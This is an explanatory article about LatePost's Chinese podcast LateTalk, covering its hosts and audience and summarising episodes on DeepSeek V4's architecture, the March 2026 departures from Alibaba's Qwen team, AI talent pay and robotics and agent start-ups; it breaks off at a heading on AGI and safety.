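# LateTalk (晚点聊), LatePost's Chinese podcast on AI companies and the race to build large models

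## The programme, its publisher, its hosts and its audience

LateTalk (晚点聊) is a Mandarin interview podcast about technology and business. The Chinese business news outlet LatePost (晚点LatePost) produces it. The show's guests are mostly founders, researchers and investors in Chinese artificial intelligence. Episodes come out about once a week and often last around 90 minutes. The show's motto translates roughly as "the most first-hand technology interviews, the most genuine thinking from practitioners". Much of the audience listens on Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙), a podcast app that opened in 2020 and still leads China's audio podcast market.

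LatePost also publishes company news and long interviews in text. It labels its scoops 晚点独家 ("LatePost exclusive"), and many concern personnel and power inside large technology companies. In March 2026 it reported that Lin Junyang had offered to resign from the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models. The podcast draws on the same contacts. A directory entry for the show, Rephonic's *晚点聊 LateTalk*, credits LatePost as publisher but names no founder or owner for the outlet, so it is unclear who funds the programme.

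### From business at large to AI

The directory Rephonic says LateTalk launched "5 years ago". The newest episode on its entry dates from early March 2026, which suggests a launch in 2021, or in late 2020 if Rephonic rounds its figures. Telum Media, which tracks journalists' moves in the Asia-Pacific region, announced the new show in a short, undated notice, *LatePost rolls out LateTalk*. The notice describes a podcast on the internet industry, business profiles, technology and consumption. AI is not on the list, though "technology" could include it.

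By early 2026 the podcast covered little of that range. The four newest episodes in the directory were a solo review of the past year in AI, an interview with the founder of a marketplace for AI agents, an interview with the head of a robotics company and a short news episode on Qwen. The podcast no longer covered consumer brands, retail or the older internet businesses, except when a company such as Alibaba or Tencent came up as a competitor in AI.

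The programme's turn to AI was complete by the second half of 2025, judging by its episode numbers and a listener's complaint. Gao Yang (高阳), co-founder of that robotics company, had already appeared on episodes 112 and 149, and number 112 falls around the middle of 2025 if the show kept to its weekly schedule. That autumn, a listener in Singapore complained on Apple Podcasts that the programme talked about nothing but AI and had become monotonous. The turn may have begun much earlier, since a subject can take over a weekly show gradually and such complaints usually come late.

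LateTalk's focus on AI was part of a wider trend in Chinese podcasting. *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue"; 李, 2025), a Fudan University study that uses data from the podcast app Xiaoyuzhou, examined the 1,092 episodes from 2024 that the app's editors had picked for its front page and that were still online. AI was the dominant subject among the technology episodes, mainly AI start-ups, the AI industry and large models, though Apple's Vision Pro headset and Xiaomi's SU7 car also came up. Growth accelerated in 2025, when the number of people making AI content on Xiaoyuzhou rose by 187% and the number of AI programmes by 239%, according to *对话小宇宙 kyth* (连, 2026), an interview with the app's chief executive. These figures come from the company's own trend report, released at an AI event in Shanghai, but the growth itself is hard to doubt.

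Listeners need some industry vocabulary to follow the episodes. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a large neural network, such as a language model, trained on broad data. An open-weight model is one whose developers publish its trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Embodied AI (具身智能) controls robots or other physical machines, and in China it is an investment category of its own.

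Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Speakers define it differently. A guest who expects AGI soon may mean something much narrower than one who doubts it, so a forecast means little without the speaker's definition. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, including misuse and the loss of human control. Alignment is the part of that work that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend.

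### The hosts

Cheng Manqi (程曼祺) of LatePost presents the AI episodes and is the voice listeners associate with the show. Telum Media's launch notice lists Honghao Gao as co-host. A third presenter seems to have joined around the end of 2025, when a listener in China gave the show two stars and advised "the new male host" to learn from Manqi. The listener complained that the new host's remarks carried too little information and did not guide the guest, but did not name him.

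Older reviews are about delivery. In about 2024, one listener who liked the content asked whether the host was an AI, because the host read from a script so fast that the words blurred. Another found the show just right at 1.25 times normal speed. Five reviews are too few to generalise from, but the remark about a script is consistent with a programme made by a newsroom. *播客探路，看上去很美* (2026), an article on the state of podcasting by the Chinese business outlet 海克财经, describes the typical audio podcast as a long, free conversation with little editing. LateTalk's hosts prepare more than that, and reviewers judged them as interviewers.

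### Types of episode

Interviews with founders are the show's staple. Han Fengtao (韩峰涛), founder and chief executive of the robotics company Spirit AI (千寻智能), came on in early 2026, soon after his company had raised nearly 2 billion yuan at a valuation above 10 billion. In the show notes, which it publishes with each episode, LatePost compares him with his partner, Gao. Gao, born in the 1990s, came back from Berkeley to a post at Tsinghua University and represents the new generation of AI researchers. Han, born in the 1980s, started building intelligent robots in 2016, during an earlier AI boom, and had already seen investors compete for shares in companies like his. The notes open with a line from the conversation saying that 2026 is not the year in which robots must prove themselves in real use or die. A founder who has just raised money has an obvious interest in saying this, but the interview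 is still useful because Han has worked through two booms and can compare them.

Chen Yusen (陈宇森), another guest from the same weeks, founded the security company Chaitin (长亭科技) at 22, sold it to Alibaba Cloud five years later and now runs MuleRun, a marketplace where people trade AI agents. He is betting that large numbers of people without technical training will build agents, because coding by plain-language instruction has made software cheap to produce and tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code offer a new way to make agents. He compared the change to 3D printing for software. In both interviews, as is common on the show, the guest is building or financing something, and the conversation moves between their personal history and their view of the market.

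Other episodes depart from the interview format. The news episode on Qwen ran to less than 20 minutes, and the year-end review is a monologue. Some episodes explain technology at length, such as the April 2026 episode on the model DeepSeek V4. LateTalk also makes joint episodes with other podcasts, which Chinese podcasters call 串台 (*chuantai*). 李 defines this as two shows inviting each other as guests, recording one conversation and each publishing it on its own channel. The practice introduces each show to the other's listeners. It also means that the same conversation can exist under two titles, which matters to anyone counting episodes or looking for a quotation.

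An episode and a printed LatePost interview are separate documents, even when they share a guest and subject. Sometimes the print story comes first. For example, the notes to the Qwen episode link to LatePost's exclusive on the resignations, and the episode added background and corrected rumours that had spread in the meantime. In other cases the recording comes first, and an editor cuts, reorders and smooths the conversation for an article. Chinese outlets usually mark such editing with a stock phrase, and 连 uses one, describing its text as a record of the conversation "after arrangement and editing". A sentence in a LatePost article therefore shows what LatePost printed, but is weaker evidence of what the guest said on the podcast. Show notes are weaker still, since the producers write them to attract listeners and compress an argument into one striking line.

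Full public transcripts would answer most of these questions, but few exist. Rephonic offers its customers transcripts of LateTalk, and Xiaoyuzhou has added transcripts to its app. The app's chief executive, who goes by Kyth, told 连 that newer users want to get the substance of a programme with less effort.

### Episode count

Rephonic lists 153 episodes and a weekly schedule. 153 episodes over five years is about 30 a year, so either the weekly schedule is fairly recent or the early years had long gaps. Rephonic's count also lags behind the show's own numbering, which reached 163 on 30 April 2026, though the two need not match because podcasters often leave trailers and specials unnumbered. 海克财经 includes LateTalk among the podcasts that released AI episodes in May. The numbering would have passed 190 by early December 2026 if the show kept to its weekly schedule.

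### The audience

In the spring of 2026, LateTalk ranked 16th among business podcasts on Apple's charts in both China and Hong Kong, according to Rephonic. Across all subjects, it ranked 156th in China, 141st in Hong Kong and 101st in Singapore. It also ranked 214th on the American business chart, presumably because of Chinese speakers abroad. Its average rating was 4.3 out of 5, from 155 ratings. Apple's charts change daily and cover only one app, so these rankings show little more than that the programme is well established in its category.

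Xiaoyuzhou matters more in China, but the figures for it are less precise. 海克财经 names LateTalk in a group of leading and middle-ranking podcasts whose AI episodes of May 2026 each drew between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand plays on the app. The group includes 知行小酒馆, a finance show with a much broader scope, and LateTalk's own plays could lie anywhere in the range. Even the low end is respectable, since the episodes that Xiaoyuzhou's editors chose in 2024 for the front page, the most prominent spot in the app, averaged 46,806 plays, according to 李.

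Most Chinese podcasts are far smaller than LateTalk. 李 surveyed 1,540 podcasters on Xiaoyuzhou in 2025 and found a median of 189 subscribers per show, with about 2% of shows above 50,000. Only 5% of the podcasters treated podcasting as their main occupation. LateTalk belongs to a small professional minority, since its hosts are working journalists and its publisher is a news outlet. Its audience is still modest compared with those for video. In May 2026 the first episode of a video podcast in which robots talk with humans reached 1.65 million plays on the video site Bilibili, more than any figure that 海克财经 gives for AI episodes in audio.

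The Fudan study also describes who uses Xiaoyuzhou. Women make up 68% of users, more than 83% of users are between 18 and 35, and 58% live in China's largest and richest cities. Office workers in knowledge jobs make up 45% and students 29%. The average episode lasts 59 minutes, and 61.5% of users listen to an episode all the way through. The study covers the app as a whole and does not separate out LateTalk's listeners. An AI business podcast may well attract more men and more people from the industry. The willingness to listen to long episodes does carry over, and without it a 90-minute conversation about company strategy would attract few listeners.

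LateTalk's closest rival is probably the interview podcast of Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), a business journalist who covers AI, the large technology companies and venture capital. Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录* lists 161 episodes, the first dated 29 April 2022 and the latest 21 October 2026. Her conversations last from two to seven hours, much longer than LateTalk's usual episodes, and she publishes them through a studio she founded. Her show depends on her own reputation and stamina, while LateTalk can use several hosts and a newsroom's reporting, and can release a short news episode within days of an event. Zhang is known for her AI interviews but also covers other subjects. The October episode, with Qian Cheng of the robot-vacuum maker Ecovacs, dealt with fathers, sons and succession in family firms as well as robots. Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101), which Rephonic lists among the podcasts that share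 LateTalk's audience, takes its name and much of its material from the American side of the industry, while LateTalk follows the business of Chinese AI from week to week.

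## An episode that explains a model: DeepSeek V4, April 2026

Episode 163, released on 30 April 2026, is 93 minutes long and covers a single model, DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory known abroad mainly for its 2025 reasoning model R1, had released V4 about a week earlier, with the weights under the permissive MIT licence. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, other Chinese laboratories were moving away from open release at the time. The episode's title, which alludes to DeepSeek's whale logo, translates roughly as "DeepSeek V4 in detail: infrastructure whale, million-token context becomes reality, extreme efficiency optimisation".

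The conversation has no public transcript or full show notes, and machine-made summaries garble some of the names, so it is unclear who the guests were, where they worked, and who made which argument. According to a short automatic summary on traeai's topic page *什么是 DeepSeek-V4*, the general argument was that V4 keeps to the paradigm R1 made familiar, in which a model reaches better answers by writing out more reasoning first, and that its many smaller innovations and engineering work together make very long inputs practical for agents and other tasks with many steps.

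An episode about how one model works was unusual for LateTalk in early 2026. The closest episode in the preceding months was the year-end review, which had seven chapters, according to the show notes reproduced by Rephonic. One was on models, and the others were on applications, large companies, start-ups, robots, hardware and people.

### Why long texts are expensive

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Transformer, the design behind most large models, a step called attention relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and uses the weights to average the values.

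A text of *n* tokens contains about *n*²/2 such pairs, so doubling its length quadruples the comparisons. A thousand tokens give about 500,000 pairs and a million tokens about 500 billion. Longer texts also need more memory, because the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token and takes up space on the chip that could be used to serve other users.

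Agents run into both problems because their reasoning and the output of their tools pile up over a long task. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, discarded its accumulated reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and then had to work out again where it was in the task. V4 keeps the full reasoning history while it works with tools, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This is practical only if the model can process long contexts efficiently.

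### Compressing the past

V3.2 already used a form of attention that needed less compute. A small component called the indexer scored the earlier text for relevance, and the model ran attention only on the best matches. V4 keeps this selection step but shortens the text first. Most of its layers alternate between two methods.

The milder method, Compressed Sparse Attention, merges the stored entries of every four tokens into one, using learned weights. The indexer then scores each merged block. For a token *t* and a block *s* the score is

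I(t, s) = Σₕ wₕ · ReLU(qₕ · Kₛ)

Here *K* is the block's key, and the model computes 64 queries *q* for the token. ReLU replaces negative matches with zero, and the weights *w* set how much each query counts. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, keeps the 1,024 highest-scoring blocks, and V4-Flash keeps 512.

Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves so few entries that the model can attend to all of them without selecting among them. Both methods also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most and a token cannot use a merged block that includes text after it. Without this window, a token could not attend to its closest neighbours.

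With a million tokens of context, the first method produces about 250,000 merged blocks, from which V4-Pro selects 1,024, or roughly 4,000 tokens of text. The second produces about 7,800 entries, and the model uses them all. Alternating the two lets it attend to a few passages in fair detail and to the whole text coarsely. Computation still rises with length because the indexer has to score all 250,000 blocks, but from a much lower base.

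### The saving in numbers

Attention is only part of V4's computation. V4 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In V4-Pro, the router in each of these layers chooses six of 384 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, or about 3%, for any one token.

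| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Active share | 5.5% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Compute per token at one million tokens (V3.2 = 100) | 100 | 10 | 27 |
| KV cache at one million tokens (V3.2 = 100) | 100 | 7 | 10 |

V4-Pro has about 2.4 times as many parameters as V3.2 but activates only a third more per token. At a million tokens of context, it needs about a quarter of V3.2's computation for each new token and a tenth of its cache, so the same memory could hold ten times as many such conversations. These are DeepSeek's own estimates, and the advantage is largest for very long contexts, where attention accounts for most of the computation.

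V4 can process the million tokens mentioned in the episode's title, but it retrieves information less reliably at that length, which makes the long context less useful. In DeepSeek's retrieval test, V4's accuracy stayed stable up to about 128,000 tokens and then visibly declined. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9.

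### Changes to training

Three other changes concern how DeepSeek trained the model.

**Muon** is an optimizer, the rule that turns the measured error into a correction to each parameter. The usual optimizer, AdamW, treats parameters one by one, while Muon, which other researchers published in 2024, treats a whole matrix of them together. A matrix of corrections can be broken down into directions, each with its own strength. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal so that a few strong directions don't dominate the correction. In symbols, it replaces a matrix UΣVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ. DeepSeek does this with ten rounds of matrix multiplication, eight to bring the strengths close to equal and two to settle them, and reports faster convergence and steadier training. It kept AdamW for a few parts, including the input and output layers.

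Muon also caused an engineering problem because it needs each matrix whole, while large training runs save memory by splitting matrices across many chips. DeepSeek had to write a new scheme for distributing the matrices, which typically uses less than 10% extra memory.

**Connections between layers.** In an ordinary Transformer each layer adds its output to a running stream of numbers that passes through the whole network. An earlier technique called hyper-connections widens this into several parallel streams, four in V4's case, and mixes them at every layer:

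Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗFₗ(AₗXₗ)

*X* is the set of streams and *F* is the layer itself. *A* combines the streams into the layer's input, *C* distributes its output back among them, and *B* mixes the streams with each other. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. For example, if each mixing step enlarged the signal by 10%, the 61 layers in V4-Pro would enlarge it more than 300 times.

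DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, restricts *B* to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Such a matrix can redistribute the signal among the streams but cannot amplify it. Multiplying two of these matrices gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds for any number of layers. To enforce this, the software makes every entry positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. After optimisation, the wider connections lengthen the training stage they affect by 6.7%.

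DeepSeek used four-bit numbers in training V4 only during post-training, the later phase that turns a raw model into a usable one, and only for the weights of the experts and part of the indexer. A four-bit number has just 16 possible values. The optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. The software rounds that copy to four bits, converts the result to eight bits for the arithmetic, and applies the corrections to the master copy, so the model adapts to the rounding before anyone deploys it. For now the gain is mostly in memory, since current chips multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek calculates that future hardware could do the four-by-eight-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

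### Does engineering decide the race?

The strongest version of the episode's thesis is that engineering the whole system, from chips and training software to serving users, now separates the leading laboratories. Much of *DeepSeek-V4* is about infrastructure, which gives this thesis considerable support. One piece of software overlaps communication between chips with computation, and speeds up ordinary use of the model by 1.5 to 1.73 times over a strong baseline. Another runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once for training and testing agents.

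The account of unstable training is even better evidence. The error rate kept spiking, even after the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint. Two fixes worked. One chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, and the other caps extreme values inside the network. DeepSeek's engineers write that they do not yet understand why either works, and a competitor could not have derived this sort of knowledge from theory. They also write that the architecture is relatively complex because they kept many tested components to reduce risk, and that they plan to simplify it.

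However, DeepSeek has published it, which weakens the thesis, because an advantage that anyone can download does not separate laboratories for long. Outsiders can also add to it. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that the speed of running V4 improved a hundredfold within 26 days, in tests that covered Nvidia, AMD and Huawei hardware. This shows how much serving software matters, but the gain was available to anyone who ran the model.

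V4 is efficient, but it still trails the best models. Based on its reasoning tests, DeepSeek estimates the gap at three to six months, though ChinaTalk's writers thought it felt longer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated about eight months in an evaluation released the day after the episode. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, and committed to that list before seeing results. V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous summer.

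The gap varied widely by type of test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4-Pro scored 97%, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software between programming languages it scored 44% against 78%, and on difficult cybersecurity exercises 32% against 71%. On CAISI's combined scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, giving GPT-5.5 about twelve times the odds. CAISI's estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests in advance and used unpublished questions, although it is an agency of a rival government.

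The same evaluation favours DeepSeek on cost. V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, published an explainer on the day of release, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that largely matches the episode's view. It describes the scores as competitive but not the best, and efficient long context for agents as the real innovation.

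Engineering is also hard to separate from everything else that goes into a model. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with less than half the parameters. DeepSeek credits the architecture, better data and improved training, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. That summer, a new round of fine-tuning lifted V4-Flash above the April version of V4-Pro on independent tests with no change to the architecture, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. DeepSeek released a new V4-Pro in August, as Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*.

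The thesis therefore holds best for price. System engineering explains why V4 can handle a million tokens so cheaply, but not which models are most capable. It probably matters most to laboratories that are short of computing power.

### Chips and safety

The episode's title and traeai's summary don't mention chip limits or safety testing, but that isn't enough to tell whether the speakers raised them.

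*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping computation with data transfer between chips on Nvidia processors and Huawei's Ascend chips. It calculates that one gigabyte per second of bandwidth between chips is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and advises manufacturers not to add bandwidth far beyond that ratio. A design that tolerates slower links is useful in China, where American export controls restrict the supply of the best hardware. ChinaTalk also saw progress towards a Chinese stack of chips and software.

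DeepSeek's report evaluates V4's knowledge, reasoning, coding, handling of long context and work as an agent, and has no separate section on safety testing. CAISI's evaluation covered V4's skill at cybersecurity tasks but not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

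## Episodes on companies, people and strategy

### The departures from Qwen

Eight weeks before the DeepSeek V4 episode, LateTalk released its short news episode on Qwen. According to the show notes, Cheng Manqi went through the events of 3 and 4 March 2026, corrected claims that had spread without evidence, and traced the Qwen team's reorganisations since 2023.

LatePost's printed exclusive covers the same two days, and Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* reproduces it in English. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, submitted his resignation on the afternoon of 3 March. Shortly after midnight he posted on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Yu Bowen, who ran post-training, left at the same time. At about one that afternoon, Alibaba held an emergency meeting of Tongyi Lab, the division that includes the Qwen team, where the group's chief executive, Eddie Wu,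 came to speak to staff. An hour later Lin posted again, telling his "Qwen brothers" to keep working as planned.

LatePost cautiously linked the resignation to a planned reorganisation. Lin's team handled every stage of making a model, from pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) to post-training, and worked on text, images and code. Tongyi Lab wanted to split the team by function and merge the parts with the lab's other teams. This would have left Lin with less to manage. It also went against his view, repeated for a year, that the people doing pre-training, post-training and infrastructure should work more closely together.

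It is unclear which rumours the episode corrected, but several accounts from 4 March conflict with LatePost's reporting. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, thought that Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but marked this as unconfirmed. The researcher was Zhou Hao, formerly of Google DeepMind. LatePost reported that Zhou was taking over only Yu's job, and the technology outlet 36Kr reported that his exact role was still under discussion.

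*Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) described core members leaving one after another following Lin's post, including Binyuan Hui, the head of Qwen's coding models. Hui did post a farewell, but according to LatePost he had already left for Meta in January, two months before the apparent walkout.

It is less clear whether Lin chose to leave. In *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen*, Feng cited a Qwen contributor who wrote that leaving had not really been Lin's choice. LatePost reported that the resignation surprised Alibaba, which makes a dismissal less likely. But a manager may also feel he has no choice when his employer is about to break up his team.

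### How the team got there

Alibaba formed Tongyi Lab at the end of 2022 and made Lin technical lead of Qwen, according to *今年最火90后* (2026), a profile in the Chinese venture-capital outlet 投资界. A member of the lab told LatePost that the team had developed in a part of the company that few people noticed, which let it concentrate on improving the model, though that ended with the boom of 2023.

Qwen then expanded into work that other parts of Alibaba were already doing. It built image and speech models although Tongyi Lab had separate teams for both, and it developed models for robots alongside another group in the lab. From the middle of 2025 it also built its own infrastructure team, taking on work that Alibaba Cloud had mostly done before. 36Kr reported that Qwen had at one point proposed merging with the lab's image-generation team, but the merger did not happen. By early 2026 Qwen was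 almost a complete AI laboratory inside a larger one, and Alibaba had to either accept the duplication or break up the team.

LatePost warned in the show notes that the episode mainly gave the view of front-line researchers, and that the company's thinking would become clearer with time. Management did describe the events very differently. At the emergency meeting, executives called the change an expansion that would bring more people and resources, and denied any infighting. Jiang Fang, the chief talent officer, admitted they had explained it badly. Staff asked why outside start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while the Qwen team ran short. Zhou Jingren, who heads Tongyi Lab, answered that resources were tight and that the difference had historical causes.

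Management also had commercial reasons to be dissatisfied. LatePost reported that some executives thought Qwen 3.5, released on Lunar New Year's Eve, was half-finished. Others inside the company worried that giving models away reduced income from selling access to them. ByteDance, which kept its models closed, was competing hard with Alibaba in cloud services, and heavy holiday subsidies had done little to close the gap between Alibaba's Qwen app and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. Researchers thought Alibaba was breaking up a successful team, but executives measured success by cloud sales and app users, where the team's record was mixed.

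### Qwen and Lin after March

Wu replied publicly on 5 March. According to the news site DoNews, he promised to keep releasing open models, spend more on research and set up a group to support work on foundation models. In June, 钛媒体's *林俊旸出走三个月后，阿里用Token Foundry结束了英雄时代* reported three reorganisations in ninety days and said Alibaba's "era of heroes" had ended.

In early August, though, Alibaba announced that its newest Qwen model beat Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, as Nusca (2026) reported in Fortune's technology newsletter. The model, Qwen 3.8-Max, is Alibaba's largest so far, and developers may customise it, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *千问前负责人另起炉灶* (2026). Qwen was therefore still improving and still open five months after Lin left. It is impossible to tell from outside whether the departure slowed the team down.

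Lin announced his own company, Pragmatik Labs (语用科技), on 12 August. It plans to build general agents for office and industrial work and embodied systems that carry out long tasks in the physical world, according to 第一财经's *腾讯跟投阿里千问前负责人* (2026). Its shareholders include a Tencent company and a state-controlled Shanghai fund. Lin did not disclose a valuation, but 投资界 had reported one of 2 billion dollars in June, when the company had no product, no revenue and no public name. HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and Gaorong Ventures each invested 100 million dollars and Tencent invested 20 million, for a combined stake of about 11% at that valuation.

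### Maimai and the price of talent

Lin's valuation is an extreme case of the job market that episode 133 covered six months before he resigned. The guest on 17 September 2025 was Lin Fan (林凡), founder and chief executive of Maimai (脉脉), a Chinese careers platform where people keep professional profiles, look for work and discuss their employers. The conversation covered demand for AI staff, including interns who earned 4,000 yuan a day. At 22 working days a month, that is 88,000 yuan a month, or about a million yuan over a full working year.

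That figure shows how much some companies would pay a few students. To know what AI interns usually earn, a listener would need the median and the number of interns it covers.

Lin Fan's evidence on the labour market comes largely from his own company. An automatic summary on BestBlogs covers what seems to have been a different podcast appearance, in which he discussed a "2025 Talent Migration Report". According to the summary, the job market had warmed from "cold" in 2024 to "mild" in 2025, partly because DeepSeek had made AI cheaper to adopt. Workers were moving into AI, chips, robotics, smart hardware and cross-border e-commerce, where pay was rising, and out of traditional finance and property. Because the summary is machine-made, it is a weak source for exact findings.

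Maimai has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells recruitment services to employers and memberships to individuals. Both are easier to sell when employers fear a shortage and employees think they could earn more elsewhere. A striking salary also brings publicity. The data can still be good, since a careers platform can detect a change in hiring long before it appears in official statistics. The likelier problem is that the data are incomplete, because Maimai can count its users and the jobs employers advertise there, but laboratories often find their most sought-after researchers through supervisors, published papers and friends.

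The Qwen departures suggest why a company might pay an intern so much. Lin Junyang, Yu and Hui all joined Alibaba straight from university, Lin in 2019 and the other two in 2022, and all three worked on Qwen's early training. At 32, Lin became the youngest person at Alibaba to reach P10, a very senior grade. An employer that finds such people early gets years of work from them before other companies know about them. But Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reported that Lin's exit had raised questions about whether Alibaba could retain its talent.

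### Founders outside language models

Judging by Rephonic's list, LateTalk released its interviews with Chen Yusen of MuleRun and then Han Fengtao of Spirit AI (千寻智能, Qianxun) between the year-end review and the Qwen episode, so both date to February or the first days of March 2026. Han's co-founder, Gao Yang, had appeared for the second time in episode 149, probably around January. LateTalk thus ran two long interviews with the robotics company's co-founders in roughly two months, around the time of its latest funding round.

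Han is betting that robots won't have to prove themselves in real use in 2026. If they did, a company like his would have to pick a narrow job, such as moving boxes in one type of factory, and make it profitable right away. Otherwise, he can spend his investors' money on more general abilities and look for large customers later. He has also worked through one boom already, so he has reason not to assume that an enthusiastic market means he must deliver soon.

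Alex Zhou of Qiming Venture Partners, one of China's best-known venture investors, puts more weight on revenue than Han does in KrASIA's *Qiming's Alex Zhou on staying half a step ahead*. Valuations above 10 billion yuan are increasingly common in AI and robotics, and Spirit AI passed that mark in the funding round before the interview. Zhou argues that scarcity and enthusiasm can raise valuations, but only revenue and commercial use can sustain them. Han and Zhou could both be right, since a robotics company may not need large sales in 2026 but may still need them before its money runs out.

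Later evidence supports Han on the timing. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the robot maker Unitree, said that robots were still years from their "ChatGPT moment" (Fortune, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, 2026). Unitree had just gone public and its shares had soared, so Wang had little to gain by lowering expectations, and his caution carries more weight than Han's. The longer wait also makes Han's position riskier, because several more years of development will take several more rounds of funding.

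The trouble at Qwen also mattered to the embodied-AI industry. LatePost reported that many Chinese companies in the field build on Qwen's open multimodal models, so their costs would have risen if Alibaba had closed them. Lin is now looking for money and engineers for Pragmatik Labs, in the same field as Han.

Chen is betting that people without technical training will build agents, which depends on whether they have something to sell. For example, an accountant could turn a method of checking invoices into an agent and sell it to other firms on MuleRun.

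The weak point is that if anyone can make an agent in an afternoon, customers may prefer to make their own rather than pay for somebody else's. A marketplace works only if its agents contain something that buyers can't easily reproduce, such as professional knowledge, long testing or access to data. Chen's comparison with 3D printing suggests the same difficulty, since cheap printers let hobbyists make many objects at home. Most people still buy finished goods, but that is a good sign for MuleRun only if agents turn out to be hard to make well.

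Yang Linfeng of Onion Academy (洋葱学园), a company that teaches school subjects through short animations, was a more sceptical guest. He appeared in episode 167, released by mid-June 2026, and its title includes his warning that using AI for shortcuts kills genuine learning. According to the show notes, Yang thinks AI makes educational content only a little faster to produce. He expects it to disrupt exam-centred teaching, but thinks pupils still need schools and have to go through the process of learning. He believes independent study requires willingness, ability and tools, and that AI mainly provides the tools.

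Onion makes five- to eight-minute animations and stayed out of large live-streamed classes when they were fashionable. Yang argues that such classes would have struggled to meet pupils' new needs even without "double reduction", the Chinese government's 2021 restrictions on private tutoring. He has a commercial reason to warn against shortcuts, since a chatbot that does children's homework competes with Onion, which teaches them to do it themselves. The notes also list the main objection to his approach, that independent study suits only a minority of children.

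### The review of 2025

The solo review came out shortly before the Spring Festival of February 2026. It has seven chapters, including one on the contest between ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The host connected them to earlier LateTalk episodes and LatePost's reporting, so the review also works as a guide to the show's archive. In the notes, LatePost said big AI news was certain to come during the holiday. DeepSeek had released R1 just before the 2025 Spring Festival, and Qwen 3.5 came out on Lunar New Year's Eve in 2026.

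The monologue has no public transcript, and its chapter headings don't show how the host ranked the three giants. LatePost's printed report on Qwen, published a few weeks later, compares how they organise their work. ByteDance lets several teams compete on the same problem and divides work on its main Doubao model by training stage. Tencent, by contrast, put model training and infrastructure under one person, Yao Shunyu, in 2025. Alibaba had changed less than either, then chose to divide Qwen by function just as Tencent was bringing its teams together. The three companies evidently disagreed on how to run a model laboratory, so it is hard to call Alibaba's plan either an obvious mistake or standard practice.

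Caixin's *Cover Story* (2025), published a few weeks before the review, described how the race to train ever-larger models had become a contest over users, hardware, talent and capital, leaving once-celebrated start-ups with difficult strategic choices. The start-ups' models remained more competitive than that suggests. In August 2026 Alibaba compared its new flagship model with Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a company with Alibaba's resources was unlikely to choose a rival that no longer mattered. However, strong models do not guarantee a sound business, and the giants can pay for theirs with other income.

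### What each kind of evidence can establish

The firmest facts in these episodes are the dates, job titles and reporting lines in LatePost's reporting on Qwen, because other people could check them. They were enough to correct the story that Hui had followed Lin in leaving. TechNode (2026) credited LatePost in its own story on Lin's resignation, and Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* called it one of China's most reliable technology outlets. LatePost's explanation of why Lin left is much less certain, because it relies on unnamed people close to him and on his earlier arguments about how teams should work.

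Such reporting can't show whether AI workers in general are paid more than they were a year ago. Maimai's data could show that if the company published its sample and medians, but the data wouldn't help explain why any one person resigned.

An interview with a founder is good evidence of how that person reasons, but not that the reasoning is correct. It is most useful when the guest commits to something listeners can check later, as Han did with his remark about 2026. Chen's forecast has no date, but MuleRun's sales will test it, because the marketplace needs customers who keep paying for agents they could have made themselves.

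## What guests say about AGI and about safety

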